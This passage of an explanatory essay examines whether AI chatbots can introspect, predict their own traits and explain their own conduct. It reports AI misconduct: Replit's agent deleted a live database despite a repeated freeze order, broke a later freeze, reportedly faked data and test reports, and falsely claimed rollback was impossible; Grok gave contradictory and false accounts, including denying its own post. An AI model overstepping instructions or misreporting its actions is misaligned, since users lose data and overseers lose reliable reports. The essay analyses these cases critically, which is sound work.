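5. Count a success if the reply is coherent, claims a detection before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among the Claude models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the most effective injection layer and strength. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect anything. When it failed, it often just denied detecting a thought. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting one but added that the ocean remained calm.

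Lindsey tested whether an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to anything by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims detections as a pretext for talking about the injected concept. When told it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the model still detected 18% of injections. These controls make the evidence for grounding and internality fairly convincing, but Lindsey acknowledges that the fourth criterion has only indirect support.

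Even when a model correctly detects an injected thought, it may invent other details in its report. For example, Opus 4.1 wrote that an injected thought about dust felt "artificially prominent in my processing". The experiment confirms the injection and its subject, but not the description of how it felt.

In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model's answer drew on its earlier internal state, and an experimenter could produce a false answer by altering that state.

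### Detection rates and false alarms

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open models and traced where the ability comes from. A version of Gemma 3 27B that had only learned to predict text often claimed to detect a thought, but just as often without an injection as with one. Among the intermediate versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, real discrimination first appeared after the stage of post-training that makes preferred replies more likely. The team also removed from the finished Gemma model an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, and detection rose sharply. The first two columns of figures below are the measured rates, and the likelihood ratios follow from them:

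| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims a detection when there is an injection | Claims a detection when there is none | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | Likelihood ratio of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | 0.93–0.99 | 1.01–1.05 |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0.0% | Very high | 0.89 |
| After post-training, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 0.39 |

A "yes" from the finished model is excellent evidence of an injection, but a "no" is hardly any evidence against one. If the probability of an injection starts at 50%, a "no" lowers it only to 47%. With the refusal pattern removed, a "no" lowers it to 28%.

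In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, yet its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A denial therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the information. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, however, a prompt that described injections as "strong associations" led to more false alarms and fewer correct detections.

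Critics have questioned what a detection shows. Hahami and colleagues (2025) showed that answers to "did something change?" partly reflect a general shift toward answering yes, though no such shift appeared in the controls on Opus 4.1. Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may only be registering that something is abnormal, without also representing its own state.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to meet the first objection. The model sees ten labeled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none", so a general tendency to say yes can't produce the right label. A program reads the answer from the model's first output token, so no model judge is needed. On average, three small open models found the right word in 44%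 to 66% of trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten words.

Those rates are high partly because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common. Without an injection, Qwen named a word in 11% of trials, Gemma in 12% and Llama in 37%. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama's false-alarm rate reached 87%. A result of zero false alarms therefore applies only to the models and questions tested, and a tester has to measure the rate again for each new task.

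Zou and colleagues also found small groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two in a later layer influence which position it reports. Resetting the middle-layer heads could suppress the report even when the later heads still carried the location. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had similarly found that detecting a concept and naming it rely on largely separate parts of the network.

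This work strengthens Lindsey's case that an internal change can cause a report without passing through the text. On the second objection, Zou and colleagues accept that the models may be detecting an anomaly, but they count this as introspection if the report is grounded, internal, and does more than turn the injected concept into words. Whether to call such detection "introspection" is largely a matter of definition, but detecting a real internal condition does not establish that a model can describe its own character.

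### Control over internal states

A model with access to its own states might also be able to change them on purpose. Lindsey told models to "think about" aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and found that they represented aquariums internally. When Lindsey told them not to think about aquariums, the representation was weaker but still stronger than usual. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) reported that models could control their internal activity using feedback, as people do in neurofeedback, where they watch a measure of their brain activity and try to change it.

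Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, argue that this control may not require any access to internal states. In the earlier study, a model saw sentences labeled according to its internal activity, with one label for morally good sentences and another for bad ones. The model could succeed by writing another morally good sentence, as could anyone who had read the examples.

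Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut. They told each model to maximize a score but output the same fixed sentence every time. After each turn, a probe measured whether the network represented the sentence as, for example, positive or negative, and the model received only its score, from 0 to 100. Positive readings earned high scores in one condition, negative readings did in another, and scores were random in a third. If a model could control its state, its readings should drift in different directions under the first two conditions over the 50 turns.

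The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 combinations of model, layer, dataset and measure. That is more than chance would explain, but every effect was small (less than half a standard deviation), and most came from one dataset or one model. In the sentiment test, readings from the middle layer rose over time under all three conditions.

The study weakens Ji-An and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite, because the models had to find a hidden target by trial and error, which makes an ability hard to demonstrate. It has less bearing on Lindsey's detection results, because reporting a state is a different task from changing it. The aquarium experiment did test control, but the target was named in the instruction, so the model didn't need privileged access.

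### From one state to a trait

An injected concept is present at a specific time and place in the network, often at an unnatural strength. Narcissism, in the behavioral sense, is instead a pattern across thousands of conversations, most of which aren't taking place when someone asks the model about it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know such patterns. They used nine sets of tests on behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In the sycophancy test, for instance, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The model then had to predict its rates, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates. The sample covered nine models, three of them tested both with and without extra reasoning. The averages were:

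| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, given the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

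Asking a model about itself therefore predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI in general. In some of the tests, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. The newest models were not detectably better than the small ones at describing themselves, even though Lindsey's strongest results came from the most capable models. When given the test questions, models made predictions that added a little to what other models' behavior already showed, with a partial correlation of 0.12. This could reflect slight self-knowledge or just good reading of the questions.

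The word "you" had one clear effect, on predictions of harmful behavior. Models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A user who wants a forecast would therefore do better to ask how AI assistants tend to behave, since that answer is about as accurate and less flattering.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why self-prediction can work for a single reply but fail for a trait. The same computation that forms the reply would also produce the report, so training can connect the two. A trait is a rate across many situations, which depends on how the whole network responds to different inputs, so no single computation contains it. When the researchers trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, predictions improved for the kinds of questions used in training but not much for others. The training also changed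 the models' behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

The trained preferences in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment show that this limit has exceptions. Those preferences applied to every choice the model made for a character, and the largest model learned to report them. But they consisted of only five numbers, the training instilled them through many examples, and nobody had taught the model what to say about them. A developer who has trained one simple tendency into a model under similar conditions has some reason to ask the model about it. Beitman's question to ChatGPT met none of these conditions, because narcissism is a group of behaviors, no known training had set out to instill it, and post-training had already taught the chatbot how to talk about itself.

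## Chatbots' explanations of their own conduct, checked against the record

When a chatbot does something odd or harmful, people usually ask it why. Its answer is a self-report about one event rather than a broad trait, so outsiders can sometimes check it against a log, a recording or a company's statement. Several incidents from 2025 left enough evidence for such a check.

### The database that came back

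In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. An agent is a chatbot that can also take actions, in this case writing code and running commands. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

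When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and admitted to running unauthorized commands and panicking when database queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025). It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted on July 19 that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

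The confession combined claims of very different quality:

| What the agent said | What it could have drawn on | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | The session's commands and their results | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion |
| It had broken the freeze | Lemkin's instructions | Lemkin's posts and SaaStr's account agree |
| A rollback was impossible | Replit's documentation | The rollback worked |
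| It had panicked | Its own internal state | Nothing either way |

According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Replit's public quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent apparently had neither text in its input and answered anyway. Missing information is enough to explain the answer, which SaaStr calls a lie. It doesn't explain the agent's other reported conduct. Lemkin also complained of invented data and false reports about a test, and SaaStr says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion.

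The false claim about the rollback made the agent look worse than it was. Lemkin believed the claim at first, and according to SaaStr, this nearly prevented the recovery. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

The agent also said it panicked, but nobody has a record to check that against. Fortune presents the panic as something the agent admitted, while SaaStr repeats the word, in quotation marks, in its own account of the causes. A commenter on a Tom's Hardware report suggested that such words come from the training text. That seems likely here, because people who destroy data at work often say they panicked.

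Replit then gave the agent access to its internal documentation. This should make the agent's answers about rollbacks more accurate, but not its answers about panic.

### Five answers about one suspension

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can question it in public. On August 11, 2025, X briefly suspended the account. Afterwards, Grok gave these answers about what had happened:

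- It told one user that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, as Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports.
- In French, it blamed its use of statistics on homicide rates by race, which it said many users had reported. BOOM quotes this answer and the next one.
- In Portuguese, it suggested bugs or mass reports.
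- It told a reporter from the news agency AFP that an update in July had loosened its filters, and that its blunter replies had then triggered flags for hate speech.
- When another user asked whether the suspension had happened at all, it replied, "No, it's not true," and called the story likely misinformation, according to The Daily Beast.

The last answer was false. Some of the others overlap, but they can't all be the main reason. X gave no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason. He had an interest in playing the matter down, so his remark doesn't establish the cause, but he was probably right about Grok. X made the decision outside the model, so unless someone put the reason into Grok's input, its answers could only be guesses based on the question and other text it had processed.

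The answer to AFP shows how convincing such a guess can be. Grok had caused a scandal in July by inserting antisemitic comments into its replies, and xAI had apologized. Because the scandal and the suspension were both real, an answer linking them sounds informed even if the link is invented. Someone who asked only once would also have had no sign that other users were getting different reasons.

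### The instruction that was really there

Three months earlier, Grok had given an explanation that was partly right. For several hours on May 14, 2025, it replied to unrelated questions by bringing up the racist conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. One person had asked about a baseball player's statistics, and another how many times the television company HBO had changed its name.

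Grok's explanations varied this time too. It attributed the replies to "a programming quirk" in a post that User Mag quoted and that has since disappeared. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, it told another user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* quotes a post in which Grok mentioned an instruction without being asked. When Fortune (2025) asked about the HBO reply, Grok wrote that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the theory.

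Grok gave its explanation before xAI published one, so it could not have copied xAI's. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* places xAI's statement late on Thursday, May 15, after Grok had given the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the changed prompt. In the statement, which 404 Media added the next day to its story *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI reported an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

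xAI confirmed that there had been an instruction, but not the wording that Grok gave Tufekci, which Platformer warned readers not to trust. It also didn't accept that the order came from Grok's "creators" as a company decision, and blamed an unauthorized change instead. Outsiders could not check that claim, and xAI had its reputation to protect. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed the prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. This was presumably another guess, since an instruction in a prompt doesn't normally include the name of whoever inserted it.

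Grok later retracted the correct part. In a reply quoted in a text on The Present Age (2025), it denied that its creators had instructed it to accept the theory and gave "an over-weighted subset of training data" as the cause. If the quotation is genuine, the reply contradicted xAI's statement. One possible reason is that xAI had already removed the instruction, so Grok could no longer read it. The reply linked to a Business Insider article, so Grok may have drawn on news coverage instead.

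### Reading the input and knowing oneself

A system prompt is text, so a model can repeat or summarize it as it would an email that a user had pasted in. This most likely explains what Grok got right in May. Grok may also have picked up the idea by reading posts from the many people who already suspected an instruction.

Outsiders reached the same conclusion without relying on Grok. According to Platformer, two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also pointed to the system prompt, because editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output if you don't care about side effects. Grok's explanation therefore didn't require privileged access to its own workings, although Grok did have the advantage of seeing a text that xAI had not shown to the public.

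Developers can also produce an obsession without an instruction. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had created the fixation by changing activity inside the network, so the model's input contained no instruction it could quote. Grok's partly correct answer in May is no reason to expect that a model could explain such a fixation. Narcissism, if a chatbot has it, would also more likely come from training than from one line in a prompt.

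In a case from July 2025, Grok answered a user in the first person as if it were Musk, and a screenshot of the post spread. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* quotes Grok telling people that the image "is manipulated—I don't respond in first person as Elon". The journalist Kat Tenbarge had a screen recording that showed the post was real. Grok had used a claim about how it generally behaves as evidence that the post was fake, but the post showed that the claim was false.

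It therefore helps users to ask where the chatbot could have found its answer. A statement about an instruction or a command may come from text in the input, and a log or a published prompt can confirm it. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt, which lets outsiders check some of these claims. A statement such as "I panicked" or "I don't do that" has no such text as its source unless someone has supplied it.

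### Apologies for advice never given

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, has shown that ChatGPT will apologize for advice it never gave. The model could check the transcript if the user is complaining about advice from the current conversation, but it may have no way to check what it said in an earlier one.

When a chatbot apologizes for things it didn't do, its real apologies become less informative. Suppose a chatbot always apologizes when a user correctly accuses it of bad advice, and apologizes half the time when the accusation is false. An apology then only doubles the odds that the accusation is true (a likelihood ratio of 2). These rates are hypothetical, and Shane's demonstration doesn't supply real ones, but it does show that an apology isn't proof that the chatbot gave bad advice.

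There is also a philosophical argument that listeners can't draw the usual conclusions from such apologies. A person's sincere apology shows that they remember the act, accept that they did it, regret it and mean to avoid it in future. A chatbot that apologizes for something that never happened has no act to remember. Even after a real error, it normally starts its next conversation without any trace of its promise to do better.

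People also make empty apologies, especially when forced to, and listeners give these less weight. An apology that a user demands from a chatbot deserves no more weight than a forced human one. Lemkin asked Replit's agent to write an apology letter to the company's support staff. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, advises against forcing such admissions.

An apology may not improve the chatbot's behavior for the rest of the conversation, even though it stays in the input and might work as a reminder. After the agent admitted to violating Lemkin's instructions, he resumed work and tried on July 20 to impose another freeze. By his account, the agent broke it within seconds. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary use, where a chatbot readily admits an error and then often makes another.

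The companies' statements about these incidents carried more weight than the chatbots' because the companies could change their products and be held to their word. When the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part", that did not commit anyone to doing anything. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, a change that users could check and that made another such accident less likely. xAI's apology for Grok's antisemitic comments appeared on Grok's own account, but it came from the company.

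A chatbot's confession can be as unreliable as its denial. Replit's agent said it had destroyed backups that still existed, and Grok denied writing a post that it had written. The tone of their answers, whether humble or defiant, did not indicate which parts were true.

### What a handful of cases can prove

One verified false explanation refutes the idea that a chatbot must know why it did something. The rollback and the screen recording are strong cases because the evidence against the chatbot doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The August suspension is weaker evidence about any single reason Grok gave, since nobody outside X knows the true one, but its answers clearly conflict.

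Such cases can't show how often chatbots explain themselves wrongly, because journalists have little reason to report that a chatbot correctly explained a bug. Suppose a chatbot gives a million explanations of its conduct and 2% are false. If the press covers one in 10,000 of the false ones and one in a million of the true ones, readers will see about two false explanations for every true one, although 98% were true.

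The sample is also narrow. Apart from Shane's demonstration, the cases involve only two products, and Grok appears in most of them partly because it answers in public. Much of the Replit story relies on screenshots that Lemkin posted, which The Register describes only as apparent output from the agent. Masad did confirm the deletion. All the incidents date from 2025, and newer models' explanations may be more or less accurate. To estimate an error rate, a researcher would have to choose the explanations before knowing whether they were right, and would need a reliable record to check each one against.

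## When the model points to its developers

In May 2025, Grok blamed xAI for its replies about South Africa. A chatbot can answer a question about its character in the same way. Suppose a user asks whether it is narcissistic and it replies, "Any arrogance you notice comes from how my developers trained me, so it isn't really mine." This sounds candid, and the user could easily take it for an answer. Blame deflection means attributing a trait or an act to someone else, here the developers, as if that settled the question about the system itself.

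### Four claims in one reply

A reply like this can run together four claims:

1. Training caused the behavior.
2. The developers are responsible for it.
3. The system is therefore not at fault.
4. The system therefore doesn't have the trait.

Training may well have caused the behavior, and the developers may well be responsible for it, but the system can still have the trait. A man who learned to shout from his father still has a temper, and his colleagues still have reason to be careful around him, even if he has a good excuse and his father deserves much of the blame.

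The origin of a disposition doesn't affect whether something has it. A glass is fragile because of how a factory made it, but it is still fragile. Likewise, if training made a chatbot arrogant, the chatbot is arrogant. It is contradictory to attribute a chatbot's arrogance to its training and then deny that it is arrogant.

Pointing to someone else is relevant to whether the model has the trait when the cause lies in the situation. A person who falls because somebody pushed her isn't clumsy. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a push is an instruction in the system prompt, which probably explains Grok's fixation in May 2025. Such an episode is weak evidence of how the model behaves without the instruction. Training, however, changes the weights, which are the same in every conversation. A tester who can run the model with and without the system prompt can separate the two causes. Someone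 who uses only the app can't, but the app behaves the same way whichever is the cause.

It is harder to say whether the system is at fault. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses psychological theories of blame to distinguish causing an outcome, being responsible for it and deserving blame for it. Showing that someone caused an outcome doesn't establish that they are responsible for it, or that they deserve blame if they are. In one of these theories, by the psychologist Kelly Shaver, people judging a harmful act ask whether the person who did it foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted voluntarily. A good excuse can reduce the blame even if the person is still responsible.

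Language models may not foresee or intend anything in the sense that blame requires. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that their technical design makes it hard to hold them responsible for advice. A model learns to predict the next token, keeps no memory of its own between conversations and picks its words partly at random, yet it presents itself as a counselor. This is a serious argument that the system is not at fault. But the paper lists sycophancy among the features that stand in the way of responsibility, so its argument assumes that models flatter their users and can't be used to show that they don't.

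The choice of word can also affect the answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared how models and people judge patients whose habits, such as smoking, may have contributed to their illness. Models that don't reason before answering held patients less responsible for the disease than people did, and this difference grew when the question was about "fault". So a chatbot that accepts responsibility for an error but denies fault may be reacting to the word "fault".

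### Chatbots as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, July 2026 version) contains some of the most vivid statements by chatbots about their makers. The team treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The researcher played a supportive therapist and asked about their early years, relationships, failures and hopes, using questions meant for human clients. No prompt described training as harmful.

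Gemini compared reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred replies, to an adolescence under "Strict Parents". It wrote that it had "learned to fear the loss function", the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. It called safety testers' attempts to trick it "gaslighting on an industrial scale" and wrote that these attempts had made it cynical. Grok described "invisible walls" and a lasting hesitation that it attributed to its early training. ChatGPT's answers were more guarded and described having to refuse requests as "a boundary that I didn't personally choose but I'm responsible for enforcing".

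Claude declined the role. It said that it had no feelings and would not treat the questionnaires as measures of its inner experience, and it turned the concern back toward the user. A developer can train a model to refuse as well as to confess, so the refusal doesn't show what Claude would have said about its training if it had taken part.

Most of these statements don't fully deflect blame. Gemini blamed the testers for its cynicism, but it also said it was cynical. ChatGPT separated the origin of its refusals from the responsibility for them, which the invented reply about arrogance does not do.

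Gemini's answers also included a specific "memory" of a "100 Billion Dollar Error", a mistake about the James Webb telescope. An earlier Google chatbot made that mistake in 2023, long before the tested versions of Gemini existed, and the press covered it widely. The "memory" is therefore much more likely to come from what people wrote about the error than from anything that happened to the model.

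To find out what produces such stories, Khadangi and colleagues ran 525 further sessions with two versions of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini. They marked each answer for eleven themes, such as punishment or shame, pressure from evaluation, fear of replacement and limits, without knowing which setting the answer came from. Four experiments varied the setting:

- **Memory of the conversation (200 sessions).** When the team asked every question in a new chat, the answers contained 96.4% as many themes as those given in one continuous conversation.
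- **Interruptions (100 sessions).** Halfway through some sessions, the therapist told the model that it felt no shame and didn't regard evaluation as punishment. The themes did not become detectably less common.
- **Restrictions on language (125 sessions).** When the team forbade words about training, explicit mentions of it fell from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers. The total number of themes also fell, but shame appeared about as often as before. In another setting, a performance review without a therapist produced roughly as many themes as therapy did, and more in Grok's case.
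- **The interviewer's manner (100 sessions).** After the open questions, the team asked the seven questions of the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, one at a time.

The GAD-7 gives a total between 0 and 21. For people, 10 to 14 counts as moderate anxiety and 15 or more as severe. The interviewer's manner made an enormous difference:

| Interviewer's manner | Average score | Sessions in the moderate or severe human range |
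|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, with a gentle reframing after each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary-setting, asking the model to say so if a claim to feelings would mislead | 0.00 | 0% |

When asked afterwards, the models recognized the questionnaire in every session, so recognition can't explain the difference. One boundary-setting session has no score because the model declined all seven questions.

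### A stable pattern or a role

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable pattern of describing themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint. In their view, the models can produce this content in many settings, and the interviewer's manner determines whether they present it as an emotional confession or a technical description. They do not claim that the models suffer or that the pattern has a particular location in the network.

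The main alternative explanation is role play. A model's training data includes many therapy transcripts and many articles about how developers train AI, so it can combine the two when someone asks it to play a therapy client. Khadangi and colleagues consider role play but reject it as incomplete. However, in their summary of ten tests, three results fit role play, seven leave it undecided and none counts against it. Nine of the ten results fit the stable pattern.

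Some of the evidence for the stable pattern is also weaker than it looks, because the prompts asked for that content. The questions included what stood out about the model's earliest "days" and how it related to the people who evaluate it. A chatbot has no childhood, so its training is the obvious thing to describe, whether or not the conversation is framed as therapy. The boundary-setting prompt explicitly told the model to describe its constraints and how its makers had designed it to behave. Technical descriptions of constraints remained common under that prompt, which may show only that the models followed instructions.

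The first answer in each session contained the same number of themes on average whether or not the later questions came in new chats. This shows that the themes don't need a long conversation to develop. But at that point the model had received exactly the same text in both arrangements, so the result can't distinguish role play from a stable pattern. The therapist's contradiction also mentioned shame and punishment, and Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept those subjects in the conversation.

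The two readings are partly compatible, since a model can play the same role consistently across conversations. Role play explains the anxiety scores well, because a lasting anxiety would not vanish when the interviewer becomes more formal. It doesn't by itself explain why Gemini's stories contained more shame than Grok's. Differences in post-training are a likely reason. On either reading, a chatbot's description of training as punishment is poor evidence of what training was like. The study did not test whether models that talk this way are more cautious or more sycophantic in new conversations, although Khadangi and colleagues suggest testing this.

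### Claude's account of a political slant

*Anthropic's Claude AI confesses it's been trained to protect Israel* (Cook, 2026) describes an exchange in late 2026, with no therapy involved, between Claude and John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat. Menadue asked Claude to summarize a report by Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur, on media coverage of Gaza. By Cook's account, Claude criticized Albanese instead of summarizing her report.

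When Menadue questioned it, Claude replied that it was "trained on vast quantities of Western media and US government framing". It called the result "a form of structural bias" and said its attempts at balance too often relied on that framing's assumptions. It added that Anthropic works within the same Western political and economic environment and that there was pressure not to appear to side against powerful states. It advised Menadue to treat its first response on such subjects with caution.

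Readers can examine Claude's explanation without settling whether its first answer was slanted, which people will disagree about. Claude blamed the bias on its training and, less directly, on its developer's position. It did not use either to deny the bias, so pointing to its developer did not deflect the question about itself.

The explanation is plausible, because a model can pick up a slant from its training text, but Claude can't look through that text to see which parts produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and without bias toward any position. "My training" therefore covers at least two influences that may work against each other, and Claude had no evident way to tell how much each contributed. Its explanation could still be right, because post-training may fail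 to remove a slant learned earlier.

*When the Machine Has a Master* (2026), a blog post, describes an exchange with Grok about the same rapporteur. Grok's reply defended scrutiny of Albanese's report and added, unprompted, that other major AI systems would probably disagree because of "anti-Israel bias" in their training data. Claude and Grok both attributed a political slant to training data, but the slants were opposite. A large model's training text contains enough political writing to make either explanation sound reasonable, so each needs evidence beyond the chatbot's answer.

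Researchers who have tested models for a political slant have been more careful than Claude about its cause. A study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models handled criticism of authorities differently in countries where the law restricts it, such as China and Saudi Arabia (reported in Fortune, 2026). The board said it could not determine why. It suggested hidden biases in the training data, as Claude had, but also that companies might have weighed their legal and business risks. Claude may therefore have presented the most common hypothesis as a finding.

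Cook does not treat the reply as self-knowledge either. He accepts that Western sources skew the model, but he attributes the confession to sycophancy, since Menadue had shown that he wanted to know why the first answer was skewed. *When AI “Confesses”* makes a similar point about ChatGPT's confession of bias. A model can criticize itself fluently by drawing on the many criticisms people have published, and a morally charged question makes it likely to do so.

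Claude told Menadue that he would get the same response if he started again, which was easy to check. Anyone with the same version of Claude could send the original request in 20 new conversations and count how often it criticized the rapporteur instead of summarizing the report. Repeating the test with reports by officials with different political views would show whether Claude did this mainly to one side. This could establish the slant even if its cause remained unknown.

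### Whom models blame when they have a choice

If models tend to protect themselves, they should judge their own acts leniently and blame others readily. The evidence on this is mixed, and none of it comes from tests in which the model had to choose between blaming itself and blaming its developer.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* found that models rate an action as less risky when they think they have just taken it. In one example, the experimenters forced the model to click a phishing link, and it rated the risk 20% lower.

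A small bias of this kind also appeared when models shared an outcome with a partner. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), 800 simulated players, all run by Llama 3.3 70B, played a foraging game in pairs. Each player chose one of nine locations. Locations farther out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of capture by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. After each round, a player divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for a capture between itself and its partner on a scale from 0 to 1.

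Llama's players claimed slightly more credit than blame, by an average of 0.031. This self-serving bias was less than half as large as the 0.081 found among 764 people who had played the same game. People also blamed themselves more after a capture if they had made the riskier choice, and this link was stronger than the corresponding one for credit. In the model, the link for credit was stronger. The experiment used only one model, with personalities assigned by the prompt, and a fellow player is very different from the company that built the system.

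Other results are evidence against self-protection. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of traffic accidents in which either a human or a machine had been driving. GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, rated the machine as more blameworthy and more responsible for the harm, even when the accident was identical. The difference appeared again in a new accident scenario that was unlikely to be in the training text. If GPT-4 were loyal to machines in general, it should have been more lenient. But it may not group itself with driverless cars. People in earlier experiments had also judged the machine drivers more harshly, so GPT-4 may have learned their view.

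*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) comes closest to counting excuses. Six leading models tried to identify which of several texts a 17-year-old had written. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked each model to explain its reasoning. A word search of the 603 explanations found only four in which a model blamed the text or the setup, three of them from DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek V4 also mentioned stereotypes the most, in 68 of its 114 explanations, often to criticize its own reasoning. The search may have missed subtler excuses. The explanations also concerned mistakes in a guessing task, where a model has little reason to mention its developer.

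### How people divide the blame

People readily name developers as a cause, too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the basic version, a user asks the AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to do so by hacking. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. The ratings for blame were almost the same.

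The ratings for cause and blame diverged when the user ordered the hacking. Participants rated the AI 62 for cause but 47 for blame, and the user about 87 for blame. They thought the order partly excused the AI, even though it had helped cause the theft.

In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have predicted the hacking. In another, the tests had revealed the danger and the developer released the system anyway to beat its competitors. Participants judged the developer a strong cause in both versions. This lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. The result goes against the idea that blaming the developer should absolve the AI, though the stories were fictional and the participants came only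 from the United Kingdom and the United States.

In a study by Mello and colleagues, participants read six descriptions of an AI home assistant and rated how responsible the assistant, its creators and others were for its actions. Those who held the AI more responsible tended to hold the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68. This correlation is between people's opinions, whereas Carro and Lagnado changed the story and measured the effect on the ratings, so both results can be right. Making the assistant more humanlike also led participants to blame it more.

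Mello and colleagues see a bad incentive here, because a company could escape some blame by making its product seem more like a person. By that reasoning, the reply "this was a failure on my part" may be more convenient for a chatbot's company than "my developers did this to me". This makes it hard to explain a reply that blames the developers as something a company would train on purpose.

### Why a chatbot might name its developers

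A chatbot that points to its developers may have learned that answer from its training text. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people discussed scenes in which a chatbot behaved badly. Some blamed the developer, reasoning that developers cause anything the technology does, and others blamed the user for not walking away. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, 13 participants held the model responsible in a scenario about hidden reasoning, 11 blamed the company and two blamed the user. The human writing used to train a chatbot probably contains all these opinions many times over. That explains how a chatbot could give the developer as an answer, but not why it would name the developer rather than the user.

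That choice may be more likely because post-training teaches many chatbots to deny that they have feelings or wishes of their own. A chatbot trained this way can't easily say "I wanted to impress you", so it may say "I was trained to be agreeable" instead. If so, it should attribute virtues such as patience to its developers as much as it does its faults.

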